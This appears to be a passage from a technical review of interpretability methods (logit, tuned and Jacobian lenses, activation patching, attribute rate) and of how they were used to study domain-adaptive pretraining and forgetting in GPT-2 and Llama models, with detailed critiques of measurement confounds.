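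Here $t$ and $t'$ are token positions, and the logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. On six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept absent from both the prompt and the answer, the Jacobian lens recovered that concept most reliably and the tuned lens least. On prompts that required several steps of reasoning, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for a concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

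This doesn't contradict the 0.89 correlation, because Belrose and colleagues looked for directions that affect the predicted next token, while Gurnee and colleagues looked for intermediate steps. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's output at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore suited to measuring how early the next token becomes predictable, and the Jacobian lens to identifying which concepts the model is working with. The Jacobian lens's developers ran the comparison on tasks that matched its purpose, but they also describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

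The Jacobian lens has its own weaknesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the lens works best at roughly 38–92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and decodes only single tokens. If "photoperiodism" splits into several tokens and only "photo" appears in the readout, that token could belong to many other words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, calls the lens useful but limited and recommends it for generating hypotheses about unusual model behaviour.

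### Using one lens on two models

Researchers who compare checkpoints with a tuned lens can train new maps for each checkpoint or reuse the base model's. Belrose and colleagues tested reusing them on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They trained one lens on each model, then copied LLaMA's maps and offsets to Vicuna while keeping Vicuna's own unembedding. On RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, the copied lens diverged from Vicuna's real output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than the lens trained on Vicuna did. The two lenses did not differ significantly on conversations with an AI assistant. They conclude that fine-tuning had little effect on the representations the lens uses.

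A token of English text is about four bytes long, so 0.3 bits per byte is a little over one bit per token. That is noticeable, though it applies only to the worst case. The result on conversations is also slightly weaker than it sounds, because both lenses were trained on RedPajama and neither had been fitted to conversational text.

Instruction tuning is a reasonable stand-in for light domain adaptation, since both adjust a pretrained model's weights, but a poor one for heavier adaptation. Vicuna learned to hold conversations, which mostly use words that LLaMA already predicted well. The vocabulary in the scientific papers that Gururangan and colleagues used was much less familiar, and the Tibetan texts from the previous section are an extreme case. We have no good reason to expect a penalty of 0.3 bits for such texts, and neither of Belrose and colleagues' test sets was specialist text.

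Reusing the base model's maps could make domain words seem to appear later in the network than they do, because the maps may fit the model less well as pretraining continues. If new maps are trained for each checkpoint, a difference between checkpoints may come from the maps rather than the model. Running both sets of maps on a few checkpoints would show how much the results differ. If the base model's maps match each checkpoint's output on domain text about as well as new maps do, they are probably safe to keep.

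### Late in training and late in the network

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to relate the layer at which a model settles on an answer to the training step at which it does so. They gave multiple-choice questions to Pythia 12B, which has 143 evenly spaced public checkpoints. For each question, they recorded the earliest training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. They then used only the final checkpoint to record what they call the prediction depth, the layer after which the tuned lens's answer stopped changing.

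With the tuned lens, questions that the model settled late in training also tended to be settled in later layers on all eleven reported tasks. The rank correlation ranged from 0.16 on RTE, a logical entailment task, to 0.66 on PiQA, which tests physical common sense. The choice of readout made a large difference on some tasks. On QQP, which asks whether two questions have the same meaning, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

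Both measures record when an answer becomes stable, whether or not it is right. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the final model got only 21.4% of questions right, yet the correlation was 0.50. Some of the relationship may therefore come from near-ties, where two answers have almost equal scores and a small change from another thousand training steps or one more layer can switch the model between them.

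The study looked at pretraining from scratch, and prediction depth measures the layer where an answer settles, not which weights supply it. The results therefore don't show that a model stores late-learned domain facts in its late layers. They do suggest a possible confound in checkpoint studies. If the last facts a model learns are also the hardest, they may appear in later layers simply because they're hard.

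### Do facts appear only at the last layer?

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, makes a much stronger claim about depth, that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly in the final layers. Gao applied the logit lens to models from five families on the 817 TruthfulQA questions and recorded the earliest layer at which the first token of the correct answer entered the top ten. The share of correct answers whose first token did not enter the top ten before the final layer ranged from 26.8% for Mistral-7B to 93.4% for Pythia-6.9B, and was 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

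When the correct answer never reaches the top ten, Gao's definition assigns it to the final layer. The measure therefore can't distinguish an answer that appears suddenly at the end from one that the model doesn't have. The published breakdown for Qwen puts 702 answers in this combined group, labeled "final / never".

This problem is serious for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Many of them were kept because an earlier model answered them wrongly. In Gao's multiple-choice test, three of the models picked the correct answer on only 19–22% of questions. Scoring the first token is also a problem because many of the reference answers are full sentences that start with a word like "The" or "There", and that word's rank is little evidence of whether the model has the fact.

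In a control experiment on sentiment classification, only 0.5% of Qwen's correct answers and 2.0% of Mistral's counted as late, which Gao takes as evidence that late emergence is specific to facts. Pythia and Gemma scored 100%, but Gao excludes them because they couldn't classify sentiment without examples. Excluding them from this comparison is fair, but their scores show that inability to do a task can by itself produce the maximum score. Qwen could do the sentiment task and got most of TruthfulQA wrong, so the difference between its 0.5% on sentiment and 85.9% on TruthfulQA may largely reflect what it can and can't answer.

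Gao also checked the result with a tuned lens, which gave almost the same share for Qwen (85.7%). However, the two lenses agreed on the exact layer for only 74.9% of questions. We calculate from the published averages that the other answers first appeared, on average, around layer 23 of 28 with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens. Layer 8 is in the first third of the network, where Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's advantage came from its offset. Some of these early appearances may just be common opening words that the offset favours after any question.

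Another experiment changed the final normalisation of Qwen2.5-7B to find out whether it causes the late emergence:

| Change to the final normalisation | Correct answers counted as late | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 21.8% |
| Removed | 85.9% | 22.5% |
| Output × 0.5 | 85.9% | 22.4% |
| Output × 0.8 | 85.9% | 22.4% |
| Output × 1.2 | 87.6% | 24.4% |
| Output × 1.5 | 95.7% | 23.9% |

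Gao's experiment can't show that the late emergence comes from the residual stream itself or that normalisation amplifies it, though Gao concludes both. Qwen's final normalisation has no offset, so scaling its output by a positive number preserves all the ranks, and the middle column depends only on ranks. Removing the normalisation may not be informative either. By default, TransformerLens, the library behind MechLens, moves the gain into the unembedding, so the normalisation only divides by a positive number, which also preserves ranks. The increases at 1.2 and 1.5 must have another cause, perhaps rounding in 16-bit arithmetic or code that scaled something else. Accuracy can change, because sharper probabilities can reorder answers that are several tokens long, but that has no bearing on the layer at which facts emerge.

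Facts may still emerge late. In Qwen, the first token of the correct answer never ranked first before the last layer. A proper test of the claim would use only questions the model answers correctly, and would separate tokens that rank first only at the last layer from those that never do.

Gao found a late share of only 37.3% in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Instruction tuning mainly changes how a model responds, so this large drop probably has more to do with how answers begin, or with the format of the hidden states, than with new facts. A similar drop after domain-adaptive pretraining could have the same explanation.

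### Decodable, present, used and said

Saying that a model "knows" something at a layer can mean at least four different things, and people often treat a good readout as evidence of knowledge without separating them. Suppose a model reads a description of a chest X-ray, and we want to know what happens to "pneumonia" at layer 20.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The token is decodable | A vocabulary readout at layer 20 ranks "pneumonia" highly |
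| The information is present | A classifier trained on layer-20 states can separate pneumonia cases from others on new examples |
| The model uses it | Changing that information at layer 20 changes the output in the expected way |
| The model will say it | "Pneumonia" is the model's actual output |

A poor logit lens result doesn't mean that the answer is missing from a layer, as Kongmanee (2025) notes in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much a readout can miss. They showed vision-language models images of coloured objects and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was there. They then trained simple classifiers to recover the object's colour from different parts of the computation.

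For Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifier identified the colour with an accuracy of 0.85 from the hidden states of the best layer. Its accuracy was 0.62 from the tuned lens scores of two tokens, "yes" and "no", across all layers, and 0.14 from the final logits of the same two tokens, barely above the chance level of 0.12. With about as many final logits as the model has layers, accuracy rose to 0.84. The colour was therefore still in the model's output scores, but spread over so many tokens that a list of the top few words would miss it. Some of the questions mentioned the colour, which helped, but the classifiers could also recover properties that the question hadn't mentioned.

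A classifier can also succeed without detecting the property, by learning something that only correlates with it. For example, a classifier for pneumonia might detect the word "cough". Barez and colleagues recommend a control in which the classifier is trained on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

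A model can use information that doesn't appear in the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model produced "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the Jacobian lens readouts. When they asked for the part of speech instead, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model must have used the grammatical information in the first case too, because it produced an adjective. Similarly, an adapted model could use its knowledge of a disease without the disease's name ranking highly in the readouts.

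They also split each of the model's internal vectors for various concepts into a part made of up to 16 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping one concept's lens part for another's put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%. The remainder may serve some other purpose, but it had little effect on which concept the model named.

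Belrose and colleagues gave three models a sentence-comparison task in which the worked examples in the prompt had wrong answers. The tuned lens's accuracy peaked in an early layer, and by the final layer the models' accuracy had fallen to chance. So when a domain-adapted model gives a wrong answer, finding the right one at layer 15 doesn't mean that the output is about to improve.

### Activation patching

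Readouts leave the computation unchanged, so on their own they can't establish that the model uses what they decode. Activation patching tests this by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In the example from *PatchLens*, the source prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, which leads to "Paris", and the target prompt is about the Colosseum, which leads to "Rome". The procedure takes three runs:

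1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden state at one layer and position, such as layer 20 at "Tower".
2. Run the target prompt as usual and record its prediction, "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the hidden state at the matching layer and position with the saved one. Let the later layers continue from there.

In the example, the third run predicted "Paris", so replacing the state was enough to change the answer in that context. In the logit lens readout of the same state, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, so the top token alone would have given the wrong idea of its effect.

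A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the information may be at another layer or position, or the model may hold a second copy that the patch left in place. The same problem affects amnesic probing, which removes a property from the hidden state and checks whether performance falls. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance doesn't prove the information went unused, and that removal may be incomplete or may damage other information. Researchers also have to choose where to patch, so they usually repeat the test over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

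An adapted model could be tested with two case descriptions that differ in one finding and lead to different diagnoses. If the readout shows the diagnosis at layer 20 but patching changes the answer only at layer 26, the diagnosis was readable before the state at that position could determine the answer. Running the same pairs on each checkpoint would show whether training changed what the model uses as well as what the readout displays.

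### Decoding hidden states into sentences

Newer methods avoid the single-token limit by having a language model describe a hidden state in words. Patchscopes does this with a form of patching, in which the researcher inserts the hidden state under study into a separate prompt. Barez and colleagues give the example "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which prompts the model to repeat things. The researcher replaces the state at the question mark, and the model continues the text. It can write several tokens, so it could spell out a whole technical term. However, ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare a model for a state inserted from elsewhere, and the output can lose or distort part of what the state contained.

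LatentQA deals with this by training a decoder on examples that each contain a hidden state, a question about it and the correct answer. If the examples vary too little, the decoder may memorise superficial links between states and answers, so later systems such as Activation Oracles use more diverse training data. A harder problem is that a decoder can reconstruct the original prompt from the hidden state and then work out the answer itself. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and common.

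A decoder that works out the answer itself, instead of reading it from the hidden state, is especially misleading on domain text. If an early hidden state contains only "fever, cough, shadow on the left lung", a decoder with some medical knowledge could answer "pneumonia" even if the model under study hadn't yet inferred it. Giving the decoder the prompt text instead of the hidden state provides a baseline. If it answers just as well from the text, the diagnosis may have come from the decoder. Patchscopes has a related problem when each checkpoint decodes its own states, because further training changes the decoder along with the states. Using the base model to decode every checkpoint keeps the decoder fixed, but a poor result could then mean only that the base model can't interpret the adapted model's states.

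## Tracking domain-related words through the layers of an adapted model

Training on a field's text should strengthen a model's links between a term like "reinforcement learning" and many other words, such as "policy" and "reward". Following a single correct token misses most of these links, so another approach is to decode the hidden state at the term and count how many of the top tokens are related to it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced this count, called the attribute rate, to help explain how transformers recall facts. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız later used it to compare models before and after domain-adaptive pretraining.

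### How a transformer recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is ownership, and the attribute to predict is "Apple". They took prompts like this from a dataset called CounterFact and kept about 1,200 that GPT-2 XL (48 layers) completed correctly, and about as many for GPT-J (28 layers). Their account of recall has three steps:

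1. Early layers enrich the subject. Their MLPs add information about Beats Music to the hidden state at its last token, "Music".
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt, "by".
3. Later layers extract the attribute. Attention at "by" uses the relation to pick "Apple" out of what the state at "Music" contains.

Information reaches the last position through attention to other positions, so blocking that attention at different layers shows when it arrives. Each block covered nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. When attention to the subject was blocked in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%.

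In a test of the enrichment step, setting the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL reduced the attribute rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

To study extraction, they decoded what each layer's attention added to the last position. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the top token of that addition matched the model's final answer in at least one layer, compared with 31% for the MLPs. At the layers where attention extracted the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's own hidden state was about 1,000. Attention therefore does more than copy the subject's top token, and a subject's hidden state can decode to dozens of related words while the answer ranks far below them.

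### Counting related words

Let $T_\ell(s)$ be the top $k$ tokens decoded from the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at the last token of subject $s$, and let $A_s$ be a list of words related to that subject. The attribute rate is

$$\mathrm{AR}_\ell(s) = \frac{|T_\ell(s) \cap A_s|}{k} \times 100\%$$

Geva and colleagues set $k$ to 50. To build each list, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, split them into tokens, and removed duplicates, very short tokens and stopwords (common words such as "the"). The lists for GPT-2 XL averaged 1,154 tokens.

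A published sample of twelve tokens decoded from GPT-2 XL's state at layer 40 for "Iron Man" includes "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor", but also "3", "Mark" and "2020". If the list of words taken from the Wikipedia paragraphs contained eight of the twelve, the rate for this small sample would be 8/12, or 67%. If the paragraphs also happened to mention the year 2020 and someone called Mark, the rate would be 10/12, or 83%, with no change in the model.

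In both models, the rate at the subject's last token rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rates at the subject's first token, the token after the subject, and the end of the prompt. The input embeddings scored much lower. In GPT-2 XL, the average of a subject's token embeddings had a rate of 4.1%, and the best single token in each subject averaged 19.3%.

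These baselines show that most of the related words were not decodable from the start. But they vary only the position and the depth, and always score a subject against its own list, so they don't show how high the rate would be with another subject's list.

### How far the account extends

Most current domain-adapted models belong to newer families than GPT-2. Choe, Cho and colleagues tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). They used a looser attribute rate that also counts a decoded token if its embedding, taken from a separate model, is close enough to that of a listed word. In GPT models and most LLaMA models, removing early MLP outputs reduced this rate the most, as Geva and colleagues' account predicts. In most Qwen models, removing early attention outputs also reduced it sharply.

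Another test by Choe and colleagues gave a different picture of Qwen. They added noise to the subject so that the model lost the answer, restored a clean hidden state to recover it, and then cut off one component in the layer where its effect was most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting off the MLP removed 84% of the recovery, while cutting off attention removed only 8%. They suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. That's possible, but the claim that Qwen relies more on early attention then depends largely on which intervention one trusts. Studies of domain adaptation in Qwen models should therefore measure both components.

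Even in GPT-2, the 88% drop doesn't show that the early MLPs store the facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that learned to store facts in the subject embeddings, from which a separate linear map for each relation could extract the attribute. The MLP learned only to select the requested attribute. When the researchers replaced all the facts with new random ones and rewrote the embeddings to match, the old MLP still answered many questions correctly without retraining. Zeroing such an MLP would destroy recall even though the facts are in the embeddings.

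The low attribute rates of GPT-2 XL's embeddings don't rule this out, since a vocabulary readout can miss information that a linear map would find. However, GPT-2 splits many names into pieces. "Pietro Mennea", an example from Geva and colleagues, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", so no single embedding could hold the facts about him. Early layers would at least have to combine the pieces.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that language models can complete a factual prompt correctly by using other signals in it, without recalling the fact. Geva and colleagues found that some attention heads in GPT-2 XL associate "Sven" with "Swedish" and "Hiro" with "Japanese". With these associations, the model could often predict a person's nationality from the name alone. Similarly, in domain text, a model could complete "convolutional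 neural" with "network" because the phrase is common, even if it has learned nothing about what such a network does.

### GPT-2 before and after adaptation

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız reported attribute rates layer by layer in the first version of *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, released in June 2025. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 XL and the smaller GPT-2 medium (24 layers) on M2D2, a corpus that sorts text by field, and compared four versions of the model:

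- the base model
- a model adapted to papers on artificial intelligence
- a model adapted to text on culture and the humanities
- a model adapted to AI papers first and culture text second

All four models were tested on keywords from AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, such as "machine learning" and "causal inference". The culture model is a control for the effects of further training in general, and the fourth model shows what happens to AI-related words when training moves on to another field.

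For each keyword, Sharma and colleagues collected sentences with a similar meaning, split them into tokens, removed stopwords and tokens shorter than three characters, and kept the 1,200 or so most frequent. They then decoded the hidden state at the keyword's last token after each layer. They filtered the decoded tokens the same way, took the top 50, and counted how many were among the frequent tokens they had kept.

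The attribute rates were between 70% and 90%. The largest changes relative to the base model were in the early to middle layers. From about layer 30 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, the readouts shifted towards predicting the next word. GPT-2 medium showed the same trend with smaller relative changes. The researchers concluded that early to middle layers are mainly responsible for "attribute extraction" and later ones for next-word prediction. They also tracked the correct next word and made a claim about where forgetting begins.

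Relative change gives more weight to layers that start low. Suppose adaptation raises one layer's rate from 40% to 50% and another's from 80% to 90%. Both gain five of the 50 tokens, but the relative changes are 25% and 12.5%. A layer that already scores 90% can gain at most five tokens. Absolute changes, or the number of tokens gained, would make the layers easier to compare.

Sharma and colleagues also plotted probabilities by layer, with and without the final normalisation. The normalised curve is more reliable because growth in the hidden states' length can't distort it.

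Attribute rate uses ranks, which can still change if a readout omits GPT-2's final LayerNorm. According to Sharma and colleagues, Geva and colleagues' code used the normalised state for the last layer, while the formula they adopted for earlier layers multiplies the hidden state directly by the embedding matrix. This switch between readouts could cause a jump at the last layer, but it couldn't explain a rise spread over many layers.

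### Enrichment under another name

Sharma and colleagues use "extraction" for the process in early to middle layers that Geva and colleagues call "enrichment." In Geva and colleagues' earlier account, extraction happens in later layers, at the end of a prompt that specifies a particular attribute. A keyword such as "machine learning" doesn't specify a relation, so there is no single attribute for the model to extract. Only Geva and colleagues tested where extraction in their sense happens, so the two papers don't disagree about its location.

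The measurement shows only that words associated with the keyword become easier to decode in early to middle layers. The change of name matters for anyone deciding which layers to train, because "attribute extraction" sounds as if those layers retrieve the answer to a question. The measurement also doesn't separate the contributions of attention and the MLPs; Geva and colleagues needed zeroing experiments to do that.

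A different kind of measurement gives some independent support for the turn at layer 30. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) trained linear regressions on hidden states from prompts about the chemical elements. In the early and middle layers, an element's group in the periodic table was as easy to recover from prompts about its atomic number as from prompts about the group itself. In the later layers, the group became much harder to recover from the atomic number prompts. This fits the idea that late layers drop related information when it isn't needed to predict the next token.

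The attribute rate is poorly suited to showing a shift from representing the topic to predicting the next word, because many of the words that could come next are also on the list. For example, "algorithms" and "techniques" are common in text about machine learning, and they also naturally follow the phrase "machine learning". A layer that has made this shift could still score highly.

### Why long lists of frequent words inflate the rate

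The base GPT-2 XL in this study is the same model that reached close to 50% in Geva and colleagues' experiments. Both studies looked at 50 tokens and used lists of similar length, so the higher rates here, 70–90%, are probably due largely to the choice of keywords and lists. Geva and colleagues used specific people, products and organisations, and took their lists from a few dozen paragraphs about each. Sharma and colleagues used names of research areas and kept the most frequent words from a much larger collection of sentences.

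An appendix table in the first version shows the model's top 50 predictions for five keywords, before cleaning. For "machine learning", 12 of the 50 are on the list of related words, including "models", "systems", "based" and "software". For "artificial intelligence", the five on the list are "systems", "research", "technology", "could" and "may". The last two count as related words only because they are frequent and the stopword filter doesn't catch them.

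In the same table, all the other predictions for "machine learning" are punctuation or stopwords, so removing them raises the share of tokens on the list from 24% to 100%. The full method then continues down the ranking until it has 50 clean tokens. Geva and colleagues' paper describes cleaning the word lists but doesn't mention cleaning the 50 decoded tokens, which might account for more of the difference between the two studies.

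The lists also overlap. The revised version of the paper gives 15 sample tokens for each of several keywords. Eight of the 15 for "machine learning" also appear under "deep learning", including "data", "training" and "performance". Both samples include "learning", which is part of each keyword, so a readout that only repeats the input, a known failure of the logit lens in some models, could score some points.

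GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so 50 drawn at random would include an average of about 1.2 from a list of 1,200, a rate of 2.4%. But a language model's top tokens are not a random sample, because they tend to be frequent words, as do the words on the lists.

This is a particular problem when measuring domain adaptation. Papers on AI contain "model", "data" and "training" far more often than general text does, so further training on them should raise those words' scores after many prompts, while training on culture text should lower them. The culture model is a good control for the effect of extra training, but comparing the two models can't separate knowledge of AI from a general preference for words common in AI papers, because either would make the AI model score higher.

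Four controls would help to separate them:

| Control | What a similar result would mean |
|---|---|
| Score each keyword against another AI keyword's list | The rate reflects the field's general vocabulary |
| Score it against another field's list, matched for length and word frequency | The rate reflects how common the listed words are |
| Use the original list after unrelated prompts | Training raised those words' scores everywhere |
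| Remove the keyword's own words and their variants from the list | Echoing the input added little to the rate |

In the first control, what matters is the difference between the two rates. If $A_c$ is the list for another keyword $c$, and $C$ is a set of such keywords, a more specific measure is

$$D_\ell(s) = \frac{|T_\ell(s) \cap A_s|}{k} - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{|T_\ell(s) \cap A_c|}{k}$$

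The following numbers are invented. They show "reinforcement learning" at one layer, scored against its own list and the list for "causal inference".

| | Own list | Other list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Adapted model | 84% | 78% | 6 points |

The ordinary attribute rate rises by 14 points, but the rate for the other list rises by 18, so the decoded words have become more typical of AI papers and less specific to the keyword. The 14-point rise alone could be mistaken for a large gain in knowledge about reinforcement learning. The difference between the two rates is a conservative measure because a relevant word on both lists cancels out. Removing shared words first would make it more sensitive but leave fewer words to count.

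Even a gain in domain-specific words could come from a change in the readout. Swapping readouts between the base and adapted models would help show how much of the gain comes from changes in the hidden states.

### What changed in the revised version

The revised version of *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* no longer presents the layer-by-layer results in its main text. It focuses on a method for building tests of domain knowledge. It uses attribute rate only at the last layer, as an existing measure for comparison, and attribute rate performed poorly in that comparison.

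Sharma and colleagues adapted Llama-2-7B to AI papers, to other fields, and to mixtures of the two. They then checked how well each measure agreed with target ranks on a set of prompts about AI that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. A typical prompt describes something that acts in an environment to maximise reward, and the target is "agent". Models adapted to fields close to AI ranked the targets better, as one would expect, but the last-layer attribute rate showed no correlation with those ranks. It also failed to track them when Llama-2-7B trained on twelve fields in sequence, from the least to the most similar to AI. (Perplexity had problems of its own.)

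The appendix results are more mixed. For fully adapted GPT-2 XL models, the last-layer attribute rate again had no correlation with the ranks. But in a second experiment, which followed GPT-2 XL during training, the rate behaved as expected. Models whose training ended on AI papers did best and those whose training ended on materials science did worst. The rate also changed substantially within the first 500 steps, at 16 sequences per step. The second experiment's results are read from plotted curves, with no correlation reported, so they are weaker evidence than the first's. Still, they suggest that attribute rate can detect large shifts in training text even if it is too crude to rank finished models.

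The first 500 steps cover only 8,000 sequences. A model can probably learn which words are common in a field that quickly, but it would normally need longer to learn many separate facts about the field. The speed of the change is another reason to suspect that much of it comes from word frequency.

The appendix explains how to compute attribute rate at every layer but plots only last-layer values. Sharma and colleagues chose the last layer partly because differences in architecture may make earlier readouts incomparable between model families. They also cite Geva and colleagues' finding that the rate rises with depth, so the last layer should contain the end result of enrichment.

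The first reason is sound, but the problem can be partly fixed. The appendix formula uses the input embedding matrix, which is wrong for an untied model like Llama-2. Using Llama-2's own final normalisation and output matrix would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't guarantee that layer 15 is equally readable in both models.

The second reason is weaker. A rate can rise with depth in every model even if the differences between models are largest in the middle layers, and the first version of the paper reported its largest relative changes in early to middle layers. If that is right, the last layer is a poor place to look for the effects of adaptation. The results on chemical elements also suggest this, since a model may drop related information before the last layer when it doesn't need that information to predict the next token.

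The earlier layers' attribute rates may still be informative despite the failure at the last layer, but that failure removes any reason to trust them without checking. Any bias towards frequent words applies at every layer, because the word lists are the same. Readouts from early layers are also approximate, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, whereas the last layer's readout is the model's real output.

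The benchmark and the attribute rate also test different things. The benchmark checks for one correct continuation of a sentence, while the attribute rate counts many acceptable continuations of a keyword. A model could therefore get better at telling "agent" from "actor" in a definition without changing how many AI-related words it associates with "reinforcement learning". The poor agreement between the benchmark and the attribute rate is a good reason not to use the rate as a general score for domain knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the rate measures association with a topic.

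One could use Sharma and colleagues' Llama-2 checkpoints to test directly whether any layer's attribute rate follows the benchmark ranks. This would require computing the rate at every layer of the base model and the twelve later checkpoints, using control lists and the correct readout. With only thirteen models and 32 layers to choose from, one layer could easily correlate well by chance, so the chosen layer would need a second test on another field.

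## Tracking the correct next word, and the claim that forgetting starts in the middle layers

Counting related words measures how strongly a model associates a term with its field, but not whether the model can finish a sentence from that field. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* tests this too, by giving the model sentences from research papers that stop just before a technical word and recording how highly it scores that word. In the paper's first version, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız did this at every layer of their adapted GPT-2 models. They also concluded that a model starts forgetting a field in its middle layers.

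### Cutting sentences into prompts

The procedure needs no human writer and no second language model to invent questions:

1. Extract keywords such as "machine learning" from the abstracts of papers in the field. These are phrases of two to seven words, about 300 per field.
2. Split the full papers into sentences, and match each sentence to the keywords closest to it in meaning.
3. List the most frequent words in each keyword's sentences. Leave out stopwords and any word that occurs with more than 80% of the keywords, such as "learning".
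4. Look for a listed word after the tenth token of a sentence. That word becomes the target, and everything before it becomes the prompt.

One prompt for "machine learning" describes a successful approach to training large neural networks and ends with "the idea of learning through gradient descent using the". The target is "backpropagation". A model trained on many AI papers should rank this word highly, but "chain" (as in "chain rule") would also be a sensible continuation, so a rank of 5 could be a good result. Other targets test familiarity with a stock phrase, such as completing "Experience" with "Replay", or knowledge of a fact, such as naming Google as the company that proposed federated learning.

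When a target has several tokens, the benchmark ranks the first token, adds it to the prompt, ranks the next, and averages the ranks. For example, if "backpropagation" splits into "back", "prop" and "agation", with ranks of 300, 5 and 1, the average is 102. The last piece is easy to predict once the first two are in the prompt, so adaptation should mostly affect the rank of the first.

The method does well as a test of whole models. Across six base models, its final-layer ranks had a correlation of 0.99 with ranks on 281 prompts that Sharma and colleagues took by hand from a deep learning textbook. But six models is a small sample, and this result doesn't validate readouts from earlier layers.

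Word frequency can also affect this measure. The targets that improved most when GPT-2 XL trained on AI papers include "policy", "reward" and "critic", but also "proposed", "paper" and "best". "SGD", "autoencoders" and "hyperparameters" are among those that improved least. The score used to rank the targets gives extra weight to frequent tokens, which may explain some of this. Still, part of what the model learned was probably how papers are worded.

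### Rank and probability at every layer

The per-layer test used about 100 AI keywords with 30 prompts each. The researchers decoded the hidden state after every layer and recorded the rank and probability of the correct next word. Compared with the base model, the probability changed in the early to middle layers and again in the late layers, while the rank changed mainly in the late layers. The probability fell slightly at the last layer.

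Rank and probability can disagree because the probability of any token depends on the scores of all the others. If an early layer gives 90% of the probability to one wrong token, and further training reduces this to 80%, the probability left for the other tokens doubles from 10% to 20%. If those tokens keep their relative shares, the correct word's probability also doubles, but its rank stays the same. A change in probability at layer 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model has come closer to the right word there. The late changes are more convincing because they appear in both measures.

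These results also differ from the attribute-rate curves, which changed most in the early to middle layers. The attribute rate counts any related word, so it can rise when "gradient", "training" and "network" become easier to decode, even if "backpropagation" does not. It also uses the last token of a keyword, while the correct-word test uses the last token of a sentence fragment, which is "the" in the example. Attention has to bring the information about gradient descent to that position, so an adapted model could enrich its states at "gradient descent" by layer 15 but make "backpropagation" likely as the next word only at layer 35.

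The probability may fall at the last layer because that layer spreads it over other reasonable continuations, which would reduce the training loss whenever the model had been overconfident. The fall could also be an error, if the code normalised the last hidden state twice, which would distort only the last point on the curve. *BERTnesia* (2020) found a similar pattern when it tested BERT's knowledge layer by layer, with 7% of relation types best captured at an intermediate layer.

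### The claim and the best case for it

The forgetting claim concerns the model that trained on AI papers and then on culture text. Sharma and colleagues report that its losses on AI-related material first appear in the middle layers and grow in the later ones. "First" refers to depth in the network. The analysis compares finished models, so it can't show whether the middle layers also change earliest during training on culture text.

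The best argument for the claim is that layers run in order from bottom to top. If two models' states agree up to layer 15 and differ at layer 20, nothing above layer 20 can have caused the difference. The middle layers are also a plausible location, because Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add related information to the state of a subject, and training on culture text would push those same weights to add information about artists and religions instead of algorithms. If forgetting does start in the middle layers, protecting a limited range of layers might prevent much of it.

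However, the argument holds only if the states below the middle layers agree, and a logit lens is a poor way to check this. The earliest layers of GPT-2 often decode to nonsense. If culture training had changed layer 5 in a way that the lens couldn't decode, the loss would still appear only in the middle layers. Comparing the hidden states directly, for example by measuring the length of the difference between them, would avoid this problem.

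We also don't know how repeatable the curves are. The paper's first version mentions confidence intervals only for its benchmark results, and it mentions no repeated training runs. An interval over the 3,000 prompts would measure uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but it wouldn't show whether forgetting would start at the same layer in a second run on the same text in a different order. The prompts also aren't fully independent, since each keyword supplies 30 of them.

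### Percentages of very small numbers

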